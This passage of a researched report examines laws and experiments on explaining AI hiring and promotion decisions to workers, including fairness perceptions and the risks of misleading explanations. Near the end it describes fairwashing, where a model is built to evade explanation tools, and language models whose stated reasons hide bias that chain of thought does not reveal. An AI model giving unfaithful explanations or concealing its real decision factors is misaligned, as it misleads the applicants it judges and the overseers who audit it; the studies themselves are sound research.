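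The applicants' theory depends on two definitions. A consumer report is information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, that helps determine whether they are eligible for a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, usually for a fee. A score of someone's suitability fits the first definition fairly well, but it is more doubtful that Eightfold fits the second. If Eightfold only processes an employer's own applications on the employer's instructions, it is more like a software supplier than a reporting agency. If it adds information from elsewhere, the applicants' argument is much stronger.

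If the Act applied, an employer would have to tell an applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it would have to give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She could then object before the decision became final. SB 947, by contrast, requires notice only when the employer announces its decision. She could also dispute errors with the agency, which would normally have 30 days to investigate and would have to correct or delete anything it found inaccurate or could not verify.

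The Act would still not entitle her to reasons. The reporting agency doesn't have to explain the employer's decision, and a provision written with credit scores in mind lets it withhold "risk scores" and "predictors" when people ask for their files. She might therefore see the score only in the copy of the report that the employer gives her. The right to dispute is also easier to use against facts than against predictions. She could show that the report left out three years of management experience, but it is much harder to show that a rating of 2 out of 5 is inaccurate. The Act would not cover an employer that calculates a score itself from its own records, as in the invented promotion case.

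The main practical advantage of the Fair Credit Reporting Act is that people can sue under it. For a wilful violation, they can each claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving financial loss, so the total in a class action can be large. They also don't have to prove bias, unlike the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*, who allege that a vendor's screening tools discriminate.

The claims against Eightfold remain allegations, and it is not settled whether AI hiring scores are consumer reports. Even a ruling that lets the case proceed would establish only that the complaint describes a possible violation. In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on algorithmic scores for workers that supported a similar reading, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025. Applicants cannot yet count on the Act to let them see or dispute their scores.

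### What employers object to

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 7 and SB 947, largely over cost. The April version of SB 947 required an independent investigation whenever a system assisted with a dismissal, and the coalition complained that this applied whether the software contributed 1% or 99% of the decision. Legislators responded by limiting the duty to decisions that rely primarily on the system. The change spares employers a lot of paperwork for minor tools, but an employee learns nothing about a system that contributed 40% of the decision.

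The Labor Commissioner's office estimated that it would need at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year afterwards to enforce SB 7, and more if it received over a few dozen complaints a year. That number of complaints was a low estimate, according to the analysis, and nearly 17 million Californians work for wages or salaries. Employees cannot sue under SB 947, so its value to them depends heavily on whether the state funds enforcement properly.

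Some objections were more about how the rights were drafted than about the rights themselves. The coalition argued that SB 7 would let a worker "correct" every record of arriving late, because the bill did not explain what would happen if the employer disagreed. The gap was real, but the Assembly deleted the right rather than filling the gap as the Fair Credit Reporting Act does, by requiring an investigation and correcting only what turns out to be wrong or unverifiable.

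Employers also object to overlapping rules. Uber and Lyft argued that SB 947 duplicated the privacy rules and conflicted with the appeals that California law already provides for app-based drivers. A year earlier, CalChamber (2025) had objected to the draft privacy rules partly on the grounds that they encroached on the legislature's efforts to regulate automated decisions. The overlap is smaller than these complaints suggest. Only SB 947 covers small and public employers and decisions that a human has properly reviewed, and only the privacy rules cover hiring and promotion. Under the final bill, an employer that gives SB 947's notice can also skip similar notices required by other state laws, but not those required by the privacy rules.

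In reply, unions and legislators pointed to people whom software had wrongly dismissed. The Senate labour committee's analysis describes one such case. A Mr Diallo's entry pass stopped working, and security later escorted him from the building. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find out that a previous manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Mr Diallo's contract in a new computer system, and he lost three weeks' pay. A reviewer who had checked with his manager would probably have prevented this. But SB 947 might not cover the case, because the system may only have acted on a missing entry, without producing a score or recommendation.

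The unions also cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and 20% of those managers let it decide without human input. ResumeBuilder sells CV services, and surveys by such companies are weak evidence of how often software dismisses people. The case for the law does not depend on the exact figure, because an employer that already has people review dismissals has little to change.

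The coalition argued that disclosing a reviewer's evidence could expose witnesses and privileged legal advice, and that raw inputs and outputs come from proprietary systems. The first concern is serious in misconduct cases, where colleagues may have given statements. But the coalition accepted that it was reasonable to give a worker an explanation of a decision. An employer could tell the van driver that it had dismissed her for following too closely, and list the five dates, without naming a witness or revealing any code. Legislators removed the disclosures that employers opposed but did not add a requirement for this kind of explanation.

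## Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer and more trustworthy

Suppose the employee in the invented promotion case had completed six projects, but the system had missed two of them. Her correct score would be 70, so the company should have promoted her. A considerate letter explaining that the chosen colleague had more experience might make the decision seem fairer to her, but the decision would still be wrong.

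Perceived fairness is a person's own judgement on one or more of the four justice dimensions. Researchers measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "I feel the selection process was fair". Actual fairness depends on facts the person may not know, such as whether the data were correct, whether the criteria matter for the job, and whether the employer applied them to everyone in the same way. Trust is a willingness to rely on a person or system without being able to check everything they do, and people can trust an untrustworthy system.

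### Explanations of human decisions

Psychologists studied explanations long before employers used AI to judge people. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, statistically combined results from 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected perceived fairness and whether people cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than after good ones.

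In the meta-analysis, excuses worked better than justifications. An employer giving a justification accepts responsibility and defends its decision, for instance by saying that another candidate was stronger, while one giving an excuse points to circumstances it could not control, such as a budget cut. This is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to make employers accountable, because an excuse gives the person little to dispute. Blaming software for a rejection is close to an excuse, though the meta-analysis is too old to cover such cases.

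*Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 hiring samples covering 3,481 people. Explanations improved applicants' views of the employer and of how fair the procedure was. They also made applicants more motivated to do well on tests, which raised their scores on tests of cognitive ability. The effect on perceived fairness was larger in the field than in laboratory studies, which may therefore underestimate how much explanations matter to real applicants. It was also larger for personality tests than for ability tests, perhaps because it is harder for applicants to guess why an employer would ask personality questions, such as whether they are always cheerful.

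*The Effects of Legitimizing Explanations on Applicants' Perceptions of Fairness* (2003) reports a different pattern. After reading why employers use ability and personality tests, 157 undergraduates took one of each. A general explanation made the ability test seem fairer, but a specific one did not, and neither improved ratings of the personality test. The meta-analysis is better evidence on which kind of test benefits more, since a single group of students can easily produce an unusual result. But the study suggests that adding detail to an explanation will not always make a procedure seem fairer.

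The content of a rejection letter also matters. *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters*, by Gilliland and colleagues (2001), tested a theory that people feel unfairly treated when they can imagine that the employer could and should have acted differently, and that they would have done better if it had. Some letters described the qualifications of the person who got the job, others defended the selection process, and others attributed a hiring freeze to outside conditions. Two scenario studies and a field experiment strongly supported the letters about the successful candidate and the freeze.

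Both letters make it harder for applicants to imagine having been hired. A counterfactual explanation makes the better outcome easier to imagine, because the employee learns that two more projects would have earned her the promotion. The explanations that most improve fairness ratings may therefore do little to help people improve or object.

Explanations can also hurt applicants. Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett (1999), in *Explanations for selection decisions*, gave students scenarios that varied the type of information and how sensitively it was worded. Personal information about the applicant raised fairness ratings but damaged rejected people's view of themselves. An employer that surveyed applicants only about fairness would miss this harm. The harm may be justified if the information is true, but an applicant given a false account of her weaknesses could think less of herself for no reason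 and still praise the employer for its openness.

### Rejection by an AI

Researchers at the University of Graz adapted Gilliland's scenario for *Rejected by an AI?* and asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine applying to be a senior marketing manager. The application went badly, with interview questions that felt too personal, and ended in rejection. Participants read that either a conversational AI or a human recruiter had conducted the interview and selected the candidates for the next round. Half of each group read that the rejection letter explained the decision.

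| Rating, from 1 to 5 | AI with explanation | Human without explanation | Gain from explaining the AI's rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0.34 |
| Fairness of the process | 2.10 | 2.12 | 0.40 |
| Interpersonal treatment | 2.21 | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| Willingness to recommend the employer | 1.86 | 1.75 | 0.38 |

The gains in the last column account for differences in age, gender, education and past discrimination. Without that adjustment, the explanation raised outcome fairness under AI from 1.86 to 2.18, the same rating as for a human who gave no explanation. Even the highest average in the experiment, 2.32 for process fairness when a human gave an explanation, was below the scale's midpoint of 3. Participants who received an explanation still considered the decision unfair, though less unfair than those who received none. The scenario's unpleasant interview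 probably lowered every rating, so the experiment does not show that people always regard explained rejections as unfair.

When a human recruiter made the decision, the explanation did not significantly change how fair participants considered the outcome. People may assume that a recruiter has reasons even if the letter omits them, and be less willing to assume this of an AI, but the researchers did not test that. Women gave lower ratings than men, especially in the AI scenarios, and older participants gave lower ratings only when an AI decided.

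The explanation was that the top candidates had 15 years of experience, so nobody in the experiment learned how the AI had assessed the applicant. The result is good evidence that applicants react better to a job-related reason than to no reason. It is weaker evidence for explainable AI, although the researchers present it as such.

### What people think algorithms leave out

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, studied why employees object to algorithms even when managers would make the same decisions. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people in total and another experiment with 1,654 employees of an American university. They hypothesized that people think algorithms reduce qualities such as leadership to numbers and then judge those numbers out of context.

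In one experiment, 199 people read that a company had promoted or laid off half its workforce. They rated the decision's fairness at 4.92 out of 7 on average when managers had chosen the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm had. The gap was half the typical spread of individual ratings (Cohen's d = 0.50). With that gap, a random person from the manager group would give a higher rating than a random person from the algorithm group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

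Participants believed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential. An employer that tries to reassure staff by saying how much data its software uses therefore doesn't address their concern about those qualities.

The university employees read about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. They also rated an algorithm as less fair than an HR team, but the difference was small (d = 0.11, or 53% instead of 64%). The criteria mattered slightly more than who applied them. Employees preferred a process based on leadership, attitudes and potential to one based on profitability, hours and completed projects, whether an algorithm or a team ran it. Although this was a field experiment, the employees were judging a proposal that never took effect, and only about 16% of those invited took part.

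Another of the experiments tested transparency directly. Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they were about to record a video interview, and that high scorers would go on a list for future job opportunities. Half of the students also read that the evaluation would give equal weight to the content of their answers and to non-verbal cues such as facial expression, posture and tone of voice. This information made a human evaluator seem fairer (d = 0.46) but did not make an algorithm seem fairer. Newman and colleagues conclude that people doubt an algorithm can put information in context even when it has the right information.

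This seems to contradict the Graz experiment, where the explanation improved people's views of the AI more than their views of the human. The most likely reason is that telling people what a system measures can reassure them only if they think it should measure that. The Graz letter cited years of experience, which most people would accept as relevant and which software can easily count, while the students learned that an algorithm would judge their posture.

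Pomrehn and Wehner's *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management* reports a result that fits this reading. They gave 354 German employees one of twelve scenarios in which a manager or an algorithm allocated work, allocated training or evaluated performance. The more transparent versions listed what the decision-maker used, including speech rate, voice intensity, and eye and body movements. Under an algorithm, this detail made almost no difference to how creepy employees found the situation, how much they worried about privacy, or how well they thought they could show their abilities. Under a human manager, it lowered their rating of how well they could show their abilities by about half a point out of five. This may be because of what the detail revealed, since few employees would want to hear that their manager tracks their eye movements. Pomrehn and Wehner did not measure fairness,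 but earlier research links it closely to the chance to show one's abilities.

### Respect and suspicion

Explaining the criteria accurately may not help someone who objects to being judged by software at all. In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (2024), Chun, De Cremer and colleagues found that people see algorithmic evaluation as lacking respect and dignity, in addition to any bias they perceive in it.

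Explanations seem to convey some respect, since the largest gain in the Graz experiment was in interpersonal treatment. *Perceived algorithmic fairness* (2024), by Ochmann and colleagues, reports an experiment with 801 people in an online application scenario. Transparency mainly affected how respectfully people felt treated and how they judged the information they received, but so did giving the system human-like features. An employer could therefore get part of the same benefit by making its chatbot friendlier, without giving applicants any reasons.

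In *Empirical insights on perceived fairness violation in algorithm-supported managerial decisions* (2025), Klöpper and Messer had participants act as employees and do a real task for a reward. A team leader distributed the rewards alone, with optional help from an algorithm, or by leaving the decision to an autonomous system. When the distribution was unfair, participants felt more unfairly treated if they suspected that people analytics had played a part. Feelings of unfairness and betrayal increased their demands for reparation and their retaliation against the manager and the organisation.

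HCAMag's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three similar experiments with nearly 700 people in total. When AI made promotion and performance-review decisions, participants felt less committed to the organisation and more inclined to leave, and a lack of transparency made these reactions worse.

These results suggest that telling people only that the employer used AI, which is all that some laws require, could make decisions seem less fair. That gives employers a motive not to disclose their use of AI. But Klöpper and Messer's participants were reacting to rewards that really were unfairly distributed, so the results don't show that employees are better off not knowing.

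### An unusually large effect

In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, McGraw (2026) asked 275 working adults in the United States to judge a performance evaluation done by a human or an AI, with a higher- or lower-quality explanation. People rated the evaluation as fairer when the explanation was better (d = 1.79), which means a random person who read the better explanation would give a higher rating than a random person who read the worse one about 90% of the time. When the explanations were good, it made almost no difference whether a human or an AI had done the evaluation (d = −0.08).

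The direction of this result is believable, but its size probably would not carry over to a real workplace. McGraw compared good explanations with poor ones, and a poor explanation may annoy people more than no explanation would. In a short scenario, the explanation is also one of the few things participants can judge by, whereas a real employee knows her manager, her record and how the company has treated her before. Finally, people consider an adequate explanation part of fair treatment, so some of the effect of a plainly inadequate explanation on fairness ratings follows almost by definition.

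### Whether the style of explanation matters

Much technical work aims to find the best form of explanation. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested whether the form affects how just people consider a decision. Their British participants read about people whom a computer had refused something, such as a loan, a cheap insurance rate or a promotion. The researchers used four styles of explanation:

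- **Input influence** listed the factors that counted for and against the person, like a feature attribution.
- **Sensitivity** stated what change would have altered the result, like a counterfactual.
- **Case-based** described a similar person from the system's data.
- **Demographic** gave success rates for people of the same age, gender or other category.

In interviews, 19 participants thought aloud as they read the cases. One responded sarcastically to an automatic refusal of a promotion, saying, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Others liked explanations that suggested something the person could do differently, and some objected to any prediction based on what other people had done.

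The researchers then recruited 325 people online and showed each of them 12 cases, either with one style of explanation throughout or with no explanations. The style made little difference to their ratings. Another 65 people saw the same person's refusals explained in all four styles, and their ratings differed clearly between styles. They tended to judge decisions with case-based explanations as less fair than those with sensitivity explanations.

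The larger experiment is closer to a rejected applicant's situation, because she normally receives one explanation from one employer. It suggests that replacing attributions with counterfactuals would do little to make an employer's decisions seem fairer. The statistical tests compared the explanation styles with one another and not with the group that received no explanation, so they are not evidence that explanations are useless. The tests also concerned loans and insurance, so the evidence on promotions comes mainly from the interviews.

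People who said they understood the process tended to call it fair, with a correlation of 0.40 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was stronger, at 0.60, between calling the process fair and considering its factors appropriate. This is further evidence that people care about what a system measures at least as much as about understanding it.

An explanation can make a decision seem less fair by telling people something true about how it was made, so the low ratings for case-based explanations don't necessarily mean that these explanations are bad. One participant objected that a candidate could succeed even though a similar person had performed badly, since other things might have influenced that person's performance. This is a reasonable criticism of predicting performance from other people's records, and a list of attributions would make it harder to notice that the system was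 doing so.

### Explanations compared with a chance to contest

Employers can also offer human oversight or an appeal, and most experiments do not separate these from explanations. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, did. They told 267 people about Kim, whose application for a loan a bank had rejected, and varied three features of the process independently:

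1. Some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. The others saw only which information the bank had used.
2. Some read that an employee checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low. The others read that the process was fully automated.
3. Some read that Kim could not contest the decision. Others read that Kim could object and send new information to be assessed by the same process, or that Kim could have a different person decide again.

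Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received (informational fairness) but had no clear effect on procedural fairness overall. The chance to contest improved procedural fairness, while oversight had no detectable effect on it. In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did.

Yurrita and colleagues also asked how fair the process was overall. Each extra point in the rating of procedural fairness was associated with a rise of 0.87 points in overall fairness, compared with only 0.27 for informational fairness. These are correlations, so they do not prove that procedure causes the overall judgement. Still, an employer that offers an explanation without an appeal is probably improving the kind of fairness that people care about less.

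The results for the appeals are less encouraging, because ratings of Kim's chance to be heard were negative even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated it at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a reassessment by the same process, and −0.65 with a new decision by a different person. Their ratings of procedural fairness did not differ significantly between the two forms of appeal. But perceived fairness is a poor guide to which appeal an employer should offer. The two could differ greatly in practice, because a system that gave too much weight to a factor would probably do so again when reassessing the case.

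The finding on oversight seems to conflict with the survey by Wang and colleagues, in which job seekers strongly preferred a human to make the final decision. But the human in Yurrita's study only checked some of the algorithm's decisions. In an experiment on bonuses with 189 people, Newman and colleagues found a similar distinction. Participants judged the process much like one with no human in it when an HR team could adjust an algorithm's figures by up to 10%, and much like a purely human one when the team made the decision itself and could consult an algorithm. Pan, Froese and Xue (2025), in *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal*, likewise found that how decision-making power is distributed affects employees' satisfaction with an appraisal. Having a manager sign off on the software's ranking is therefore unlikely to make it seem much fairer.

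Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 other people which explanations would best help someone contest a refused loan. The most popular choice combined attributions with a counterfactual. When asked what they would want to contest, 28 people mentioned the factors or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI itself. None of them had to use an explanation to contest anything, so their answers show what people expect to be useful.

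Most people accept that a bank should look at income and debt when deciding on a loan, but they may disagree about what makes somebody ready for promotion. An explanation of a promotion decision could therefore provoke more objections to the criteria than Kim's explanation did.

### Trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies from many fields and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They conclude that explainability is only one of several influences on trust, and that developers should focus on building systems that deserve trust rather than on gaining immediate trust.

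Explanations written by language models can have the same effect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts from technical explanation tools, with or without a text by a language model. The text increased their trust and their sense of understanding. People whose sense of understanding rose more also gained more trust, though the researchers caution that this does not show that one caused the other. The study was not about employment, but an employer could easily add such a text to the attributions it shows an employee. People can feel they understand an explanation when they don't, and a fluent text might increase trust just as much even if it misdescribed how the system reached its decision.

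In McGraw's experiment, better explanations increased trust because they made the evaluation seem fairer. Among people who considered the evaluation equally fair, those with the better explanation trusted it less. This may be a statistical side effect of measuring two closely related attitudes, or a fuller explanation may have given some people more to doubt.

More trust in a system is good for an employee only if the system is right about her. An average trust rating cannot show whether explanations increase trust in correct scores and reduce it in wrong ones, which would be more useful to know.

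### Opinions and conduct

Most of the experiments on AI use vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imaginary situation. Vignettes let researchers assign explanations at random and keep everything else the same, which an employer would find difficult with real dismissals. Researchers can also compare an AI with a human who makes the same decision.

But someone who imagines being rejected loses no income and has no work record of her own to check the explanation against. The employee whose projects the system miscounted would know that she had completed six, and a letter that mentioned four would probably make her angry. Vignettes may therefore exaggerate how well a wrong explanation reassures people, even if, as the findings of Truxillo and colleagues suggest, they understate the effect of explanations in general.

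Ratings also may not predict what people do, such as how hard they work or whether they look for another job. The Graz researchers suggest that rejected applicants who receive explanations will be more likely to apply again and will perform better if hired, but they measured only opinions and stated willingness to recommend the employer. In research on human decisions, Gilliland and colleagues did record whether rejected applicants reapplied. For AI, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes contradictory results. AI management reduced motivation in some studies, while productivity rose in others, particularly when workers expected human managers to be biased.

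A better test would take place at an employer that already scores its staff. The employer would add explanations to a random half of its decisions, record who asked for a review, and have someone independently check every score. Researchers could then see whether explanations reduced requests for review only among people whose scores were right.

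## Whether explanations reveal an unfair decision

An explanation that makes every decision seem fairer does not help someone who received a wrong decision. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, proposed a stricter test, that an explanation should raise perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair. If the system is unfair, the explanation should lower fairness ratings by showing people what is wrong with it. Most experiments on perceived fairness cannot show whether explanations pass this test because they did not compare a fair system with an unfair one.

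Schoeffer and Kuehl's paper proposes an experiment but reports no results. Participants would read about people whom a computer had refused a loan. For half of the participants, the computer would approve men and women at equal rates, and for the other half it would decide mainly by gender. Participants would see one of the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues tested, except for a control group, which would see none. Even without results, the design shows that case-based explanations cannot help anyone tell the fair model from the unfair one, because the most similar person in the training data is the same whichever model made the decision.

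An explanation passes the test only if it is faithful and the person reading it draws the right conclusion. The employee whose projects the system miscounted might receive a true account of her score and overlook the mistake. Or she might read carefully but be misled because the account leaves the mistake out.

### Bias through a proxy

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as gender or race, that the law bars people from using to discriminate. A proxy is other information that correlates with that trait, as attending a women's college does with gender. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people notice bias based on either. They showed 350 Americans an AI's predictions and asked them to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had added an invented gender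 and university to real loan records, and the AI predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay. One version of the AI used gender directly, and the other used the university, which was sometimes a women's college.

About three-fifths of the participants also saw a chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the AI's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% rule of thumb. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more.

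| What participants received | AI used gender | AI used university as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | More noticed unfairness, but they approved fewer women | No more noticed unfairness, and they approved fewer women |
| Disclosure only | No clear change | More noticed unfairness if they also learned which universities were linked to women, but their decisions became no fairer |
| Disclosure after an explanation | They approved more women, but the gap with men did not clearly narrow | More noticed unfairness, and the gap with men narrowed |

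The chart seems to have given people reasons to go along with the AI. Participants who didn't see it used their own opinions of the universities, while one who did wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after the disclosure, another wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People given both an explanation and the disclosure recognised the bias more often than people given neither, but their decisions were no fairer. The disclosure therefore seems mainly to have undone the harm of the explanation.

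Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by comparing approval rates, which is open to dispute. They built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so participants who followed the biased AI also became slightly more accurate. Someone who thinks only accuracy matters would find the explanations less harmful. But accuracy is a weak justification when the data reflect supervisors' unfair ratings.

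The promotion formula may also contain a proxy, because days of absence can stand in for disability or caring duties. If the company tells the employee that she lost four points for absences, she sees no protected characteristic, and absence sounds like a reasonable thing to count. She would be more likely to see the problem if the company added that the score counts sick days and that employees with disabilities clear the cutoff less often.

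### Highlighted words and wrong recommendations

An explanation can also change people's decisions without helping them find errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and say whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use software to make similar guesses when they search for candidates online. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for each one they got right.

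The researchers built two models. One relied on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". They then chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendation. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed stereotypes. The models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. A third of the participants saw job-related words highlighted, a third saw gendered words highlighted, and the rest saw no explanation.

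| Result | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Answers that corrected an AI error | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Answers that replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often people mistook professors for teachers (percentage points) | 19.3 | 24.1 | 9.7 |

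Neither explanation improved accuracy. Participants who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who considered it most fair, but they were no better at choosing which ones to override. The explanation with gendered words halved the gap between how often female and male professors were misjudged. About half of that reduction came from misjudging fewer women, and the rest came from misjudging more men.

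The fairness ratings differed by a full point although the two models made identical recommendations. The lower rating was reasonable, since that model relied on the word "husband". The higher rating is more worrying, because the job-related words hid that the recommendations were just as stereotyped. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, earlier research has established that removing protected characteristics from a model is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it fair, and that using them sometimes benefits a disadvantaged group. An applicant therefore cannot reliably judge whether a decision was fair by checking whether the explanation mentions her gender.

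The task was hard because the researchers had excluded biographies that were too easy to classify, and professional recruiters might do better than the lay participants. But poor explanations are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers used logistic regressions, a simple type of model, so that the highlighted words would faithfully reflect how the models worked.

### Openly unfair reasons and reassuring purposes

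People rate a decision as less fair when the explanation states a discriminatory reason outright. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, told 209 Americans about Taylor, a graduate whom an AI had rejected for a software developer job. Each participant read a rejection email that gave no reason, said she lacked the necessary experience, or said the AI had rejected her "because you are a woman". On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who read the discriminatory reason rated the decision 1.91 points less fair than those who read no reason, and 2.50 points less fair than those who read about her experience. They also put more blame on the AI's developer and the company that used it, but not on the AI itself.

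Lima and colleagues acknowledge that no employer would send such an email, because the employer would be admitting to breaking the law. The experiment shows that people can recognise unfairness when it is stated outright. The result for the email about experience is more practical. Participants had no evidence that this reason was true, and a company that had rejected Taylor for her gender could have sent the same email.

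Employers can also explain what a system is for instead of how it works. Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020) studied such "teleological" explanations in *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, using a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments. When the algorithm had a fair goal, people considered the explanation fair even if the means were unfair. In the promotion case, the company could truthfully write that it introduced the score to reduce favouritism. The employee might find this explanation fair and never learn that the score penalises her for being ill.

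A revised version of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* presents the finding as good for companies that cannot or will not reveal how their algorithms work. The explanations kept customers satisfied without giving them details that might have helped them reverse a refusal. They fail Schoeffer and Kuehl's standard because they made the method seem fairer whether or not it was fair. However, the research was on customers, and a statement of good intentions may be less likely to satisfy an employee who has been denied a promotion.

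### Who took part

Few of these participants were judging a decision about themselves. Goyal's and Schoeffer's participants made decisions with an AI's advice, like a manager who reviews a ranking, while Lima's were onlookers. Their results are most relevant to human review, which several laws rely on as a safeguard. A manager who sees a plausible list of factors beside each score might approve more of the system's biased decisions than one who sees only the scores.

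A rejected applicant knows her own record and has a strong motive to check it, so she is better placed than the participants in these experiments to notice that the system missed two of her projects. But her letter covers only her own case, whereas participants who saw gender in Goyal's experiment could compare five men with five women in each round. Explanations may therefore reveal factual mistakes about a person more readily than discrimination, though these experiments did not test that.

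### Methods that disagree

Everything so far assumes that the explanation is accurate, but even accurate explanations of the same score can point to different factors. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that different methods for explaining an existing model can yield different explanations, and that a single method can yield several.

Three analysts could explain the employee's score of 64 in three different ways. One who uses LIME would report that her rating matters most, because each rating point adds eight points to the score. One who calculates Shapley values against the average employee would report that her absences counted most against her. One who calculates them against the average promoted employee would report that having only four projects counted most against her, because it lowered her score by six points and her absences lowered it by five. None of the analysts would have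 made a mistake, because they answered different questions about the same formula.

With a complex model, explanation methods also have to approximate, so they can give different answers even to the same question. The employee receives one explanation and isn't told that another method might have identified a different factor. If the explanation cites her projects, she has no particular reason to ask about her absences. The employer or its vendor chooses the method, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they chose it before or after seeing its results.

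### Innocent explanations for unfair models

A dishonest vendor can also make an unfair model produce an innocent-looking explanation, which researchers call fairwashing. LIME and some ways of calculating Shapley values use the system's scores for fictitious people, whose records often look unlike real ones. For instance, a record might contain 4.3 completed projects. The vendor can add a component that recognises such records and scores them with a harmless formula, while still scoring real employees with the unfair one. In the promotion case, the software would then report that absences have no effect, although every real employee loses a point for each day of absence. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2020.

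The evidence reviewed here doesn't show how often vendors do this, and most probably don't need to, because weak explanations can be enough to reassure people. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations containing no information about the AI produced about as much trust as real ones. An employer could get much of the same benefit from a letter stating that the system "assessed your profile against the requirements of the role".

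### Choosing among true counterfactuals

An employer can also mislead people by choosing among true explanations. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that this is a particular risk with explanations designed for recourse, which tell people what they could change to get a different decision, since somebody has to decide which of the feasible changes to mention.

In the promotion case, the company might tell her only that two extra projects would have brought her to 70, and not that a top rating or no absences would also have done so. Its letter would be true and sound helpful, and it would give her a task for next year. But if her six days of absence were sick leave, the counterfactual about absences would have led her to ask whether the company had penalised her for an illness.

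It would be hard to prove that the company did this on purpose, because the software's choice of explanation depends on the scale. A company that wanted to avoid talking about absences could choose a scale that favours projects and then say, accurately, that the software selected the explanation. An honest company could send the same letter after accepting the vendor's default settings, and the employee would see no difference.

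Sullivan and Kasirzadeh prefer explanations that aim at understanding over ones that aim at recourse. With a four-input formula, the company could easily provide this by listing all three changes and adding that each day of absence takes off a point. A model with hundreds of inputs has far too many counterfactuals to list, so someone has to select which ones to show, and it matters a good deal who does. An applicant who can put her own what-if questions to the system, as Huang and Grote recommend, could ask about absences, but only if she already suspected that they mattered.

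### Reasons that language models give for screening decisions

Language models now screen applications and can write an explanation for every decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the model's answer, and unsound if it cites factors that had no influence. The company's letter about two more projects is incomplete. Advice about "more visible leadership" would be unsound, because the formula ignores it.

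In one of the paper's examples, a model has to choose which of two people is better qualified to be a nurse. One is a 54-year-old man who is intelligent and compassionate, and the other is a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. The model favoured the woman by 74% to 26%. It could easily justify this by saying that nurses should enjoy helping people. To find out whether her gender or age also mattered, someone would have to change those details and ask again.

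To test the reasons a model gives, researchers change one fact about a candidate, keep everything else the same, and check whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that fact. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses questions about pairs of candidates that combine stereotypes with weak evidence about each person, so that the model has something it can use to rationalise a biased choice. A second language model then checks whether the explanation attributes the choice to skills, age or gender.

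Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this approach to hiring with leading models of the time. Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work in earlier tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups defined by race or gender. The models could also infer these characteristics from cues such as college affiliations. The bias did not show in the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

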